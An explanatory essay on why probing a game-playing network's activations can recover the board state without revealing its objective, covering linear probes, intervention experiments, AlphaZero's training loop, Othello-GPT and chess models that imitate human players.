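# Why a readable board state does not imply a readable objective in game-playing networks

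## What board state, evaluation and objective mean, and how researchers look for them

A game-playing neural network takes in a position, or the list of moves that led to it, and outputs a next move, often with a forecast of the game's result. To do this, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers called activations. Training adjusts the network's weights, the constants that govern the computation, until the output is good, but nobody decides in advance what the activations represent. Interpretability researchers try to work that out after training. Board games suit this work because a few lines of code can list which piece is on which square, so researchers can check their interpretations against the actual board.

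A researcher could fit a simple formula to a chess network's activations, correctly recover the contents of all 64 squares in every position tested, and still not know the network's objective. In a popular chess variant, the player who loses every piece wins, yet a strong player of either game needs to keep track of the same 64 squares.

The board state is which piece stands where in the current position. A concept is a property that people define in terms of the board state, such as king safety. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a study of DeepMind's self-taught chess, shogi and Go program, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) treat a concept as any function that turns the network's input into a number, such as 1 if the side to move has both its bishops and 0 otherwise. Reward is the score that the rules or the training process give, such as +1 for a win. A value estimate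 is the network's prediction of that score from a given position, and it can be wrong. The policy is the network's set of probabilities for the next move. Many networks compute the value estimate and the policy from one shared body, which ends in two small output parts called the value head and the policy head.

An objective is the criterion a system uses to select its actions. The alignment researchers Colognese and Jozdien similarly define an *internal* objective as "the criterion that an agent's internal action-selection mechanism uses to select ..." leading to some target outcome. Their examples include a chess engine, whose evaluation function directs the search for a move, and a thermostat, whose criterion is one stored temperature.

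On this definition, an objective is distinct from the reward. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) explains that developers choose the reward, but training selects networks by their outputs, so developers cannot directly choose whatever objective a network develops. A chess network rewarded only for wins might choose moves that gain material, because doing so wins often enough. An objective is also distinct from a value estimate, since a commentator can accurately predict the result of a game without choosing any moves.

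### One board, two opposite evaluations

The gap between board state and objective is easy to compute in losing chess. In Lichess' version, *Antichess*, the pieces move as in ordinary chess, but players must capture when they can and kings have no special status. A player wins by running out of pieces or being stalemated.

Suppose two networks have identical bodies. For any position, the body outputs 768 numbers, one for each pairing of the 64 squares with the 12 kinds of piece (six for the side to move, six for the opponent). Each number is 1 if that piece stands on that square and 0 if not. Each network then has a value head that computes a weighted sum of the 768 numbers. Traditional chess engines work much like this. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced AlphaZero, gives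 the evaluation of such an engine as *v* = φ(*s*)ᵀ*w*, where φ(*s*) is a list of hand-made features of the position *s* and *w* is the list of their weights.

The first head has the textbook weights for ordinary chess: 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook, 9 for a queen and 0 for a king. Weights are positive for the mover's pieces and negative for the opponent's. The second head, for the losing game, has the same weights with every sign reversed. In the example position, the side to move has a rook and five pawns against a knight and four pawns.

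- Ordinary chess: (5 + 5) − (3 + 4) = **+3**
- Losing game: −(5 + 5) + (3 + 4) = **−3**

The two heads lead a program to play different moves. Suppose the rook can take either the knight or a pawn, and the program plays whichever capture has the higher evaluation. The first head gives +6 for taking the knight and +4 for taking the pawn, so the program takes the knight. The second head gives −6 and −4, so the program takes the pawn.

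A formula that recovers the board from the 768 numbers scores 100% in both networks, because the numbers are the same. Looking for an *evaluation* in those numbers does not distinguish the networks either. A weighted sum fitted to predict the ordinary material balance will recover it perfectly from the losing network, because the fitting process chooses its own weights. Fitting to the head's output does not help, because a coefficient of −1 turns −3 into +3, and a quantity and its negative score the same on the usual measures of fit. The networks differ in the sign of the head's weights, combined with the rule of picking the highest output. A program that picked the *lowest* output of the first head would play the losing game. Colognese and Jozdien acknowledge a similar limit in their own detection method, which cannot distinguish an agent that seeks something from one that avoids it.

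The example assumes that both networks have the same body, but real training might build quite different bodies for the two games. The nearest real counterpart comes from Hex, which a player wins by joining two opposite edges of the board with a chain of stones, and Misère Hex, in which the same chain loses. In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021), Soemers, Mella and colleagues trained a separate network on each game for 20 hours. On the 11×11 board, each network won none of its 300 games when it played the other's game against the other network. But after 20 more hours of training on Misère Hex, the ordinary Hex network won 98% of its games against the network trained only on Misère Hex. It still won 93% when the researchers reset the last layers before the two heads and then retrained it.

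Much of what a network learns for making connections seems to be useful for avoiding them, but the evidence is limited. The transferred network had 40 hours of training, compared with 20 for the other network, and nobody examined which parts of it had survived. A network that started on the 19×19 Hex board won only 3% of its games after the same procedure.

### Reading activations with a linear probe

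The "simple formula" is usually a linear probe. Write *z* for the list of activations at one layer of the network and *c* for the property of interest. The probe predicts

*ĉ* = *w* · *z* + *b*

where the weights *w* and the constant *b* belong to the probe. The researcher freezes the network, runs it on many positions whose *c* is known, and chooses *w* and *b* to make the squared error between *ĉ* and *c* as small as possible. For a yes-or-no property the sum passes through a function that squeezes it into a probability. Reading a whole board takes one such classifier per square.

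In AlphaZero's chess network a layer has 16,384 activations, and McGrath and colleagues fitted each probe on roughly 50,000 to 100,000 positions. With so many weights to play with, a probe can latch on to accidents of the sample. They therefore added a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero, and scored the probe on positions it had not met. For numerical concepts the score is

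*r*² = 1 − Σ(*c* − *ĉ*)² / Σ(*c* − *c̄*)²

where *c̄* is the average value of the concept. A perfect probe gets 1, and a probe that always answers with the average gets 0. Where between the two a concept starts to count as represented, McGrath and colleagues say plainly, nobody can draw a clear line.

Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful probe could compute the property from other information in the network's activations, so its success wouldn't show that the network itself represents the property. However, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that when a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that no weighted sum of the activations recovers.

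A high probe score has to be compared with a baseline, and the most basic one is the score of a probe on the raw input. AlphaZero's input is a stack of 8×8 grids, one for each kind of piece, so the board is readable before the network has computed anything. The layers can't add information about the position, but they can rearrange it, which changes how easy it is to read. McGrath and colleagues give the example of an encrypted photograph, which holds as much information as the original but is far harder to make out. If a concept is easier to read from a middle layer than from the input, the network has done part of the computation needed to extract it.

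Some of that gain does not come from training, however. Even a network with random weights mixes its input into a much longer list of numbers, which gives a linear probe more features to use. Researchers therefore make a second comparison, with an untrained network of the same design. If the probe does equally well there, training did not produce the result.

Researchers use random labels to check how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word type in a language task an arbitrary label, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the arbitrary one. If a probe has high accuracy but low selectivity, its accuracy mostly reflects its own capacity. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applied shuffled labels to a task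 of tracking whether a count is odd or even. Probes with shuffled labels scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while those with real labels scored at least 99.97%.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, folds several of these concerns into one scale. The *floor* is the score that some declared set of simple inputs already allows. The *ceiling* is the best score that the full input allows. The informative figure is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

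(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Probes of the same network on two sets of gene-expression data achieved similar shares of the possible improvement over the floor, 57% and 52%, although their raw scores were 0.81 and 0.57. The floors were 0.60 and 0.13. A probe can also score below its floor. An early linear probe of an Othello network scored 0.74, while a record of who placed each disc is enough to score 0.80.

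### Why a probe cannot show use

Even a probe that passes all these comparisons shows only that information is available. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this directly in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentence pairs, so that tense could not help with any answer. They then probed for tense. For the simplest network, the probe was right 82.2% of the time, compared with 82.4% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary, mixed-tense data. Guessing would give 50%.

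Much of that came from the word representations that the networks started with, which already encoded grammar from other training. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word representations instead, accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 63%, still above chance even though tense was of no use to the task. A chess network might likewise encode the state of a square that has no bearing on its move.

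To test whether the network uses what the probe reads, researchers intervene by changing the activations and watching the output. Suppose a probe reads a bishop on c4. The researcher shifts the activations along the probe's direction until the probe reads c4 as empty, lets the network finish its computation, and checks whether the bishop's moves disappear from the policy. If the moves remain, the network does not use what the probe was reading, at least at that point and along that direction.

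A probe can read a property accurately without finding a direction that can be used to change it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) show this in *Pretty Linear Liars*, where they probed Llama-2-7B, a language model, for the birth year of named people. They replaced the component of one person's activations along the probe's direction with that of a person born in another decade. If the direction is faithful, this swap should move the predicted decade towards the second person's. The plain least-squares probe read birth years best, with an error of 0.07, but swapping along its direction left the gap to the second person's decade at 13.7, the same as with no swap. A probe with a penalty on its weights had a higher error, 0.25, but swapping along its direction cut the gap to 7.1.

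The mathematics behind this is short. Along each independent direction of variation in the activations, the probe's weight is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/*n*)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and *n* the number of examples. Without a penalty, a direction along which the activations barely vary has a tiny denominator, so an accidental covariance turns into a huge weight. The probe fills up with quiet directions that happen to correlate with the answer and do nothing in the network. A penalty keeps the denominator away from zero. Choosing a probe for its reading score alone can therefore select the wrong direction, which matters for any claim that a network "uses" its board.

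Interventions can also be hard to interpret. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues removed every direction from which a probe could read a property and measured the effect on task performance. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes their control, which removes the same number of random directions because any deletion may do some harm. Elazar and colleagues found that a property's probe score did not correlate with its importance to the task. Deleting a single direction provides weaker evidence because another copy of the information may survive elsewhere.

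Chess adds a further problem, which McGrath and colleagues illustrate with a queen pinned against its king. Any edit to the position that changes whether the opponent can capture the queen also changes other facts about the position. Editing the activations directly avoids this, but it may produce a combination of activations that no real position would cause, and the rest of the computation may then stop making sense.

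An intervention on an objective would leave the board unchanged but change which results the moves lead to. In the two-headed example, the researcher knows where the value head is and can flip its signs. Looking at how a strong player develops can help show where else to look.

### How AlphaZero learns

The method of Silver and colleagues is a loop that starts from random weights.

1. The network takes a position *s* and returns move probabilities **p** and a value estimate *v*, its forecast of the result for the side to move.
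2. A tree search, a separate program, tries out continuations. It runs 800 simulations per move, each going down the tree towards moves that it has tried little, that the network gives a high probability, or that have led to high value estimates. The rules of the game tell the search which positions follow and when a game is over. They also score any finished game that the search reaches.
3. The counts of how often the search tried each move become a new set of probabilities, **π**. The program picks its move from **π**, for both sides, until the game ends.
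4. The rules score the final position: *z* = +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss.
5. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖². The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small.
6. The adjusted network plays the next games.

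In chess, the loop ran for 700,000 training steps and 44 million games, in nine hours. The goal enters the loop through the score the rules give each ending. If the network gives *v* = +0.2 for a position and the side to move goes on to win, the error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training pushes the estimate up. If the rules scored the same ending as a loss, the error would be (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and training would push the estimate down.

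The policy head is trained to match **π**, the move probabilities produced by the search, so the game result *z* affects it only through the search. *z* also doesn't always come from a game played to the end. In the training run that McGrath and colleagues studied, 80% of self-play games were subject to resignation once the value estimate implied an expected score of 5% or less. When a game ended this way, the network's own value estimate determined the result it was then trained on.

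### Where an objective could sit

The loop leaves four candidates for the objective. The first is the rules and the training signal, where the goal is written in a few lines of readable code. This is the objective the designers intended, but it is outside the network, so someone who has only the trained weights does not have it.

The search program is also outside the network. It contains the instruction to favour moves with good estimated results, and it scores finished games by the rules, so it needs no estimate of what checkmate is worth. If the sign of every value entering the search were reversed, the program would use the same network to search for losing moves, although the network's move probabilities would still favour winning ones.

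The value head is the natural place to look for an objective inside the network, because it estimates how likely a win is. But that estimate acts as an objective only when it is used to choose moves. AlphaZero's search uses it that way. When the network plays without search and takes the move its policy head rates most probable, nothing in the design requires the policy to agree with the value head, so the two can imply different moves in the same position. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) measures this disagreement in small games whose perfect play is known. With search, AlphaZero soon reached an optimal strategy. Without it, the policy was sub-optimal, and the value head made large errors, especially in positions that rarely came up in training.

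The remaining place to look is the weights that produce the policy. They may contain a hidden evaluation of outcomes, or only a very large stock of responses that tend to win, with no number that stands for winning. Watching the moves will not settle which, because many different rewards fit the same behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reports training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then training a classifier to identify the task from a network's weights. The classifier failed, and the paper concludes that networks do not encode goals directly, because too many arrangements of weights serve the same goal. That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The networks were tiny and linear, and the information may have been present in the weights in a form the classifier could not read. The same caution applies when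 a linear probe fails on activations.

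## Othello-GPT: a readable board in a network not trained to win

Othello-GPT is a small network built like the GPT language models. It takes in the moves of an Othello game so far and outputs a probability for each possible next move. Its training does not use any information about who wins. AlphaZero's input contains the board, but Othello-GPT's input contains only the names of the squares played, so it has to compute the position from the moves.

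In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Black moves first. Each new disc must trap one or more opposing discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the mover's colour, and the trapped discs then flip to that colour. A player who can't do this passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins. Discs never leave the board, so the move list shows which squares are occupied, but working out the colour of each disc requires following every flip.

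### Recovering a board from a list of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained one version of the network on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games between human players. Both had eight layers, with 512 activations per move in each layer. The vocabulary was 60 "words", one for each square that starts empty, and nothing in the data stated that C4 lies next to B4 or that discs have colours. At each point in a game, training raised the probability the network assigned to the move that came next.

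On games held back from training, the random-play network's top choice was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship network and 93.29% for an untrained one. To check that the network had not memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, but two-layer probes did much better on the trained networks. A two-layer probe takes weighted sums of the activations, sets negative results to zero, and then takes weighted sums again. The table gives the lowest error rate in any layer. For comparison, always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

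| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

To test whether the random-play network used what the probe read, Li and colleagues chose a square and changed the network's activations until the probe reported a different colour there. Each small step was

*x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*

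where *x* is the list of activations, *L* measures how far the probe's answer is from the desired board, and α sets the size of the step. They repeated the edit in each later layer, because later layers draw on unedited information from earlier moves and partly restore the old board.

If the edited board allows *N* legal moves, the network's *N* most probable moves should be exactly those. The edit reduced the average number of wrong predictions for the new board from 2.68 to 0.12. Li and colleagues also tested 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network cannot have memorised the legal moves for those boards from its training games.

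### Mine and yours instead of black and white

The board was much easier to read than earlier linear probes had suggested. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the same random-play network but labeled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes got at most 75.0% of squares right with the old labels, but with the new ones they reached 99% in the middle layers and peaked at 99.6%.

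The first two moves of a game show why. D5 starts with a white disc. Black plays C5, which traps and flips that disc. White replies with C4, which flips a different disc and leaves D5 black.

| Position | Player to move | D5 by colour | D5 by owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Black | white | yours |
| After Black plays C5 | White | black | yours |
| After White plays C4 | Black | black | mine |

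The first move changes the colour on D5 but not the owner label, and the second does the opposite. Let *m* be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let *t* be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The colour is then *m* × *t*, where +1 means black and −1 means white. The products for the three rows of the table are −1, +1 and +1.

A linear probe given *m* and *t* can compute only *am* + *bt* + *c*. Its output should be positive for a black disc, when *m* and *t* are both +1 or both −1, and negative for a white disc, when one is +1 and the other −1. The two outputs for black add up to 2*c*, and so do the two for white, so *c* would have to be both positive and negative. No choice of weights can do this, but a two-layer probe can compute the product of *m* and *t*, which would explain why Li and colleagues' two-layer probes worked.

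This explanation requires the network to track whose turn it is, which it seems to do. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained a similar network on 5 million random games and found that linear probes could read the next player's colour with over 99% accuracy. When Baldwin switched this "turn" direction in an early layer, the later layers rebuilt the board with the colours largely reversed, and most of the high-probability moves were legal for the other player.

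Storing ownership makes sense for this task because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues found that some attention heads, the components that fetch information from earlier moves, attend only to moves by the player about to move, and others only to the opponent's.

The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added one vector per layer in the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction, instead of adjusting the activations in many small steps. Changing a disc's owner this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Erasing a disc left an average of 0.02. In this case, the network itself uses the directions used to read the board with the probe.

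The wrong labels had made a simple representation look complicated. A search for an objective could fail for the same reason, and the mistake would be harder to correct. Researchers can relabel the 64 squares of a board and try again because they know what is on each one, but they have no comparable set of known answers for an objective.

The network does not always need the complete board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in the game most squares are full and most empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder method may be enough. The board still mattered in these positions, since editing it reduced errors from 1.988 to 0.112.

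### What later work adds

The record of who placed each disc is equivalent to a board where discs never flip. It outscored an early linear probe, and in October 2026 Garg used it as the baseline for several probes of the random-play network. Most of the baseline's 80% accuracy comes from empty squares, and it is right only about 64% of the time on occupied ones.

The early probe used black/white labels. The linear mine/yours probe closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, so it must be reading the effect of flips. Garg's two-layer black/white probe closed only 45%, but it had much less training data than Li and colleagues' probes, whose published accuracy of 98.3% would close about 90% of the gap. A baseline that roughly estimated flips would lower all these figures.

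Mine/yours probes also work on networks other than the original Othello-GPT. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained networks on mixtures of Othello variants with different rules. Linear probes could still recover each variant's board, though less accurately than in networks trained on one game.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, every model's top choice was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. They then used linear maps to align one model's activations with another's, and found similarities between 69% and 97%. They regard this as stronger evidence for an internal board than probes provide.

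That seems too strong. The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and between 27% and 38% of their top choices in random games were illegal. The similarity could come from a shared but faulty board, or from other patterns in the move lists that all the models learned.

Studying individual neurons, the units inside a layer, gives a more direct account. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to predict each neuron's activity with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, trees at most four questions deep predicted 913 of the 2,048 neurons well (*r*² above 0.7). One kind of neuron responds when a particular diagonal makes a particular square legal to play.

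Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons linked to one such pattern. For squares outside the central 4×4 area, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.76% of cases where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore contribute to the move as the trees describe. But the move usually kept more than 1% of its probability, so other parts of the network must also support it.

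### What objective is there to find?

The obvious candidate for the random-play network's objective is predicting legal moves. If a position has eight legal moves and the next move in the data is a random one of them, training pushes the network towards a probability of 1/8 for each. A winning move gets the same 1/8 as a losing one, so training doesn't reward finishing with more discs. Two positions with the same legal moves should get the same output even if Black is far ahead in one and far behind in the other.

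Legality is at least partly readable from the random-play network's activations. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three violations: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping a disc, and playing out of turn. They did not test whether the network uses the directions the probes found. Even if it does, legality only divides moves into allowed and forbidden, whereas a preference for winning would rank the allowed ones.

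The training target also seems to affect which boards a network treats as different. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave Othello boards arbitrary labels of 0 or 1, trained networks further on small sets of these labels, and checked how the networks labelled other boards. Their transformer, the same type of network as Othello-GPT, was more likely to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same legal moves. On a scale where 1 means fully distinguishing different boards, it scored 0.458 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for boards with different ones. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

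None of these studies reports a probe for which player will win. The closest result is also from Vafa and colleagues, who trained networks to predict whether black or white had more discs. A transformer that had already learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. But because the first network was retrained for this task, the result doesn't show that it had originally computed the answer. The task also concerns the current disc count rather than the final result, and a few flips can overturn a lead.

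A linear probe for the current lead would probably succeed on Othello-GPT. The lead is the number of "mine" squares minus the number of "yours" squares, so adding together the weights that read each square should give a probe that roughly tracks it. But we would learn as little about the objective from this probe as we did from the material balance in losing chess.

### Games played to win

The championship network learned from people trying to win, so it might have acquired something closer to a goal. Li and colleagues compared it with the random-play network using *latent saliency maps*. For one predicted move, they edited the network's representation of each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of that move fell. The squares that mattered in the random-play network were almost always those that made the move legal, whereas many other squares also mattered in the championship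 network.

Li and colleagues attribute this to strategy, since expert moves depend on the whole board. The maps fit that account, but they show only which squares affect a move, not whether the network compares likely results. The network was also trained to predict both players' moves, with the loser's counting as much as the winner's. A network could learn which moves experts tend to play in a position without estimating who will win.

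Some of the extra squares may also reflect a less reliable board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested whether each network predicts the same next moves after different openings that lead to the same position. The random-play network did well, while the championship network failed for most pairs of openings. The paper also replaced some of each network's moves with other legal ones. The random-play network continued almost perfectly, but the championship network soon made illegal moves.

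The random-play network learned from nearly 180 times as many games as the championship network, so the two differ in more than the purpose of their games. Yuan and Søgaard's results suggest that the amount of data explains much of the gap in legal play. When they trained GPT-2 from scratch on 20,000 games of each kind, 17.7% of its top choices were illegal on championship games and 26.8% on random ones, so expert games were, if anything, easier to continue legally. A fair test of whether training on games played to win gives a network a readable goal would need millions of expert games, or a random-play network trained on far fewer games.

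### An artificial preference

Baldwin came closer to testing for a goal by adding a known preference to the data. Each simulated player favoured one corner of the board, choosing the legal move that ranked closest to it on 80% of turns and a random legal move on the rest. Baldwin trained a new network on 5 million of these games. Its moves were legal 99.8% of the time, and its predictions shifted towards the player's favoured corner within the first few moves of a game.

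This preference is a criterion for choosing among legal moves, which the random-play network lacks. But the preference belongs to the simulated players. The network's task is to infer which of the four preferences produced the moves in its input and to predict moves accordingly.

Linear probes identified the preferred corner with up to 99% accuracy. However, probes of the original network, which had trained only on unbiased games, reached 93%. A player who favours the top-left corner soon has more discs there, so a probe can usually identify the preferred corner from the board. The new network might also represent the preference directly, but the six-point difference is much weaker evidence of this than the 99% accuracy appears to be.

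Changing the preference was much harder than reading it. Baldwin added the probe's direction for a different corner to the activations. With some tuning, this could make a move near the new corner the most probable one, but the previously preferred move remained more likely than the other legal moves. Baldwin never fully reversed the preference, for example from top left to bottom right. Edits to a single layer had no lasting effect, and stronger edits gave legal and illegal moves similar probabilities.

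When Baldwin changed the player type, the board probes also immediately began to misread many squares, then returned to the true position over the next few layers. In the reverse test, Baldwin flipped a disc on C2 in the new network, and the legal moves changed but the bias towards the top-left corner remained. This is a single example, and Baldwin gives no overall success rate for the attempts to change the preference.

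The result does not show that preferences are inherently harder to edit than boards. The direction that best predicts a property may work poorly for changing it, as with birth years in Llama-2, and Baldwin's probe may have relied on disc positions rather than on whatever the network uses to favour a corner. Baldwin leaves open whether the probe or the network mixes disc positions with the preference. Games in which a player switches preferred corners halfway through could help separate them, because the earlier discs would reflect the old preference while the new moves followed the new one.

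## Chess models that imitate human players: board and playing strength

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two GPT-style networks on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess, about 120 times the number of human games available for Othello-GPT. The players varied widely in ability and nearly always tried to win. Estimating their skill can therefore help a network predict their moves, whereas it would not help with games made of random legal moves.

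### Reading the board and the rating

The networks have 8 and 16 layers, with 512 activations per character in each layer. They take in the text of a game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predict it one character at a time. The 16-layer network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It scored 64% against the chess engine Stockfish at its weakest setting, which plays at about 1300 Elo, the usual measure of chess strength. In a sample of 100 games, every game had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the network was not replaying memorised games.

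A linear probe classified each square into one of 13 categories: empty, or one of six kinds of piece belonging to either player. Karvonen fitted separate probes for White's and Black's moves, so within each probe a piece's colour also determined whether it was "mine" or "yours". Another probe used activations from turns 25 to 35 to classify White's rating as below 1550 or above 2050.

| Network | Squares correct | Rating group correct |
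|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6% | 90.5% |
| 8 layers, trained | 99.1% | 88.6% |
| 16 layers, untrained | 74.7% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers, untrained | 75.0% | 70.2% |

The board probe covers 98% of the gap between the untrained 16-layer network's score and a perfect score, and the rating probe covers 69% of its gap. The rating figure probably understates what the network has learned, since even an expert could not classify every player correctly from 30 turns. The board figure makes the result look slightly better than it is, because 99.6% accuracy per square would still leave a mistake on about 23% of boards if errors on different squares were independent.

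The clean separation between rating groups also makes the task easier. When Karvonen instead trained a probe to predict White's exact rating, its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Most players in the data were rated between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor estimate would usually be close.

### Editing the board

To test whether the network uses this board, Karvonen identified the piece that the network was about to move in each of 5,000 positions. Karvonen then erased that piece from the activations by subtracting the probe's direction for it, leaving the game text unchanged. The edit raised the share of the 16-layer network's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. It also made the positions of other pawns harder to read.

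How well an edit works depends on the layer. In the 8-layer network, editing only layer 5 gave 85.5% legal moves, but editing only the last layer gave 42.5%, barely above the 41.0% without an edit. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a 12-layer network trained on 94 million Lichess games. Probes read the board best around layers 7 and 8, but edits worked best in layers 3 to 7. In the last layer, a probe could still read 94% of squares. Davis and colleagues suggest that late edits fail because the network has already used the board by then, which would mean that the readable board in the last layer is largely left over from earlier computation.

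Davis and colleagues also tried to edit the board using a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given input, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to one recognisable thing. Their autoencoder turned 768 activations into 12,288 features.

For each edit, Davis and colleagues measured how much of the network's probability went to moves that were legal on the edited board. This share was 88.8% after linear-probe edits and about 41% after autoencoder edits. They call the autoencoder result a 41% success rate, but the network scored 41.0% with no edit because it already gave some probability to moves by other pieces, so the autoencoder edits had almost no effect. Random edits of the same size as the linear probe's left the network's top choice unchanged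 98.75% of the time, so the size of the change does not explain the linear probe's advantage.

This is good evidence against these autoencoders, but weaker evidence against the method. On average, only about 14 features were active at once. That may be too few to describe the test positions, which came from early in the game, when most of the 32 pieces are still on the board. Davis and colleagues instead think the main problem is that an autoencoder trains without labels, so nothing pushes its features to match chess pieces and squares.

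### Raising and lowering playing strength

Karvonen made a "skill vector" by averaging the activations from 2,000 games by strong players and subtracting the average from 2,000 games by weak players. The intervention is

*x*′ = *x* + α*v*

where *x* is the list of activations at a layer, *v* is the skill vector and α sets the strength and sign of the change. Karvonen applied it at every character in several layers, after checking that over 98% of moves remained legal. Each network then played 5,000 games per condition against Stockfish's weakest setting. In half of the conditions, the games began with 20 random moves. The scores below count a draw as half a win.

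| Network and starting position | No change | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Adding the vector helped only slightly from the normal starting position, and Karvonen reports results for the best settings found, which may exaggerate small gains. The improvement may have been small because the average training game had a rating of 1690, already above the network's own level, so steering it to imitate stronger players could not give it abilities it lacked.

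Games that begin with twenty random moves look like the work of very weak players, so a good predictor should expect more bad moves. The rating probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill. Adding the skill vector recovered about half of the score that the 16-layer network had lost on them, so the network could play these positions much better than it had been. The other half of the loss may reflect real difficulty with unfamiliar boards.

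### Networks that receive a rating

Karvonen's networks have to infer a player's strength from the moves, whereas the Maia networks, which also predict human moves, receive it as an input. The latest version, Maia-3, uses an architecture introduced in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, May 2026). This architecture represents the board as 64 units, one per square, and combines ordinary attention with an adjustable bias that reflects relations between squares, such as being a rook's move apart.

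Maia-3 receives the current position, seven earlier positions and both players' ratings. It converts a rating *k* into a mixture of two learned lists of numbers:

*e*ₖ = γ*e*_weak + (1 − γ)*e*_strong, where γ = (5000 − *k*)/5000

A rating of 1500 is therefore 70% "weak" and 30% "strong", while 2500 is an equal mixture. The board and the ratings are both in the input, so it would be unsurprising if both could be read from the activations. The more useful experiment is to change the rating and see what else changes.

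Maia-3 matched the human move in 57.1% of test positions. The previous best was 55.9%, from a network over four times as large that also used search. Maia-3 has a value head, but it chooses moves from its policy head. Monroe and colleagues also trained a 191-million-parameter Chessformer on games that the chess engine Leela Chess Zero played against itself. Replacing an older network in Leela with this one raised the engine's strength by over 100 Elo points. The same architecture can therefore imitate humans or play very strongly, depending on the moves it learns to predict.

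Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied what the rating changes inside a 23-million-parameter Maia-3. Litman kept the weights fixed, raised the rating from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100, and removed each of the 128 attention heads in turn. The size of the resulting change in a move's score measured how much that head mattered. The average depth of the important heads is then

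depth = Σ(layer × effect) / Σ effect

Suppose heads in layer 2 have a total effect of 6 and heads in layer 6 have a total effect of 2. The average depth, weighted by effect, is (12 + 12)/8 = 3. If the effect in layer 6 grows to 6, the average becomes (12 + 36)/12 = 4, even though the effect in layer 2 is unchanged.

A similar shift occurred for moves in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once. The average depth rose by 0.88 layers between ratings of 700 and 2500, with over half of the increase below 1200. One early head kept a roughly constant effect, while two deeper heads became four to eight times as important. For the same kind of attack by a pawn, bishop or rook, the average depth shifted by 0.52 to 0.55 layers.

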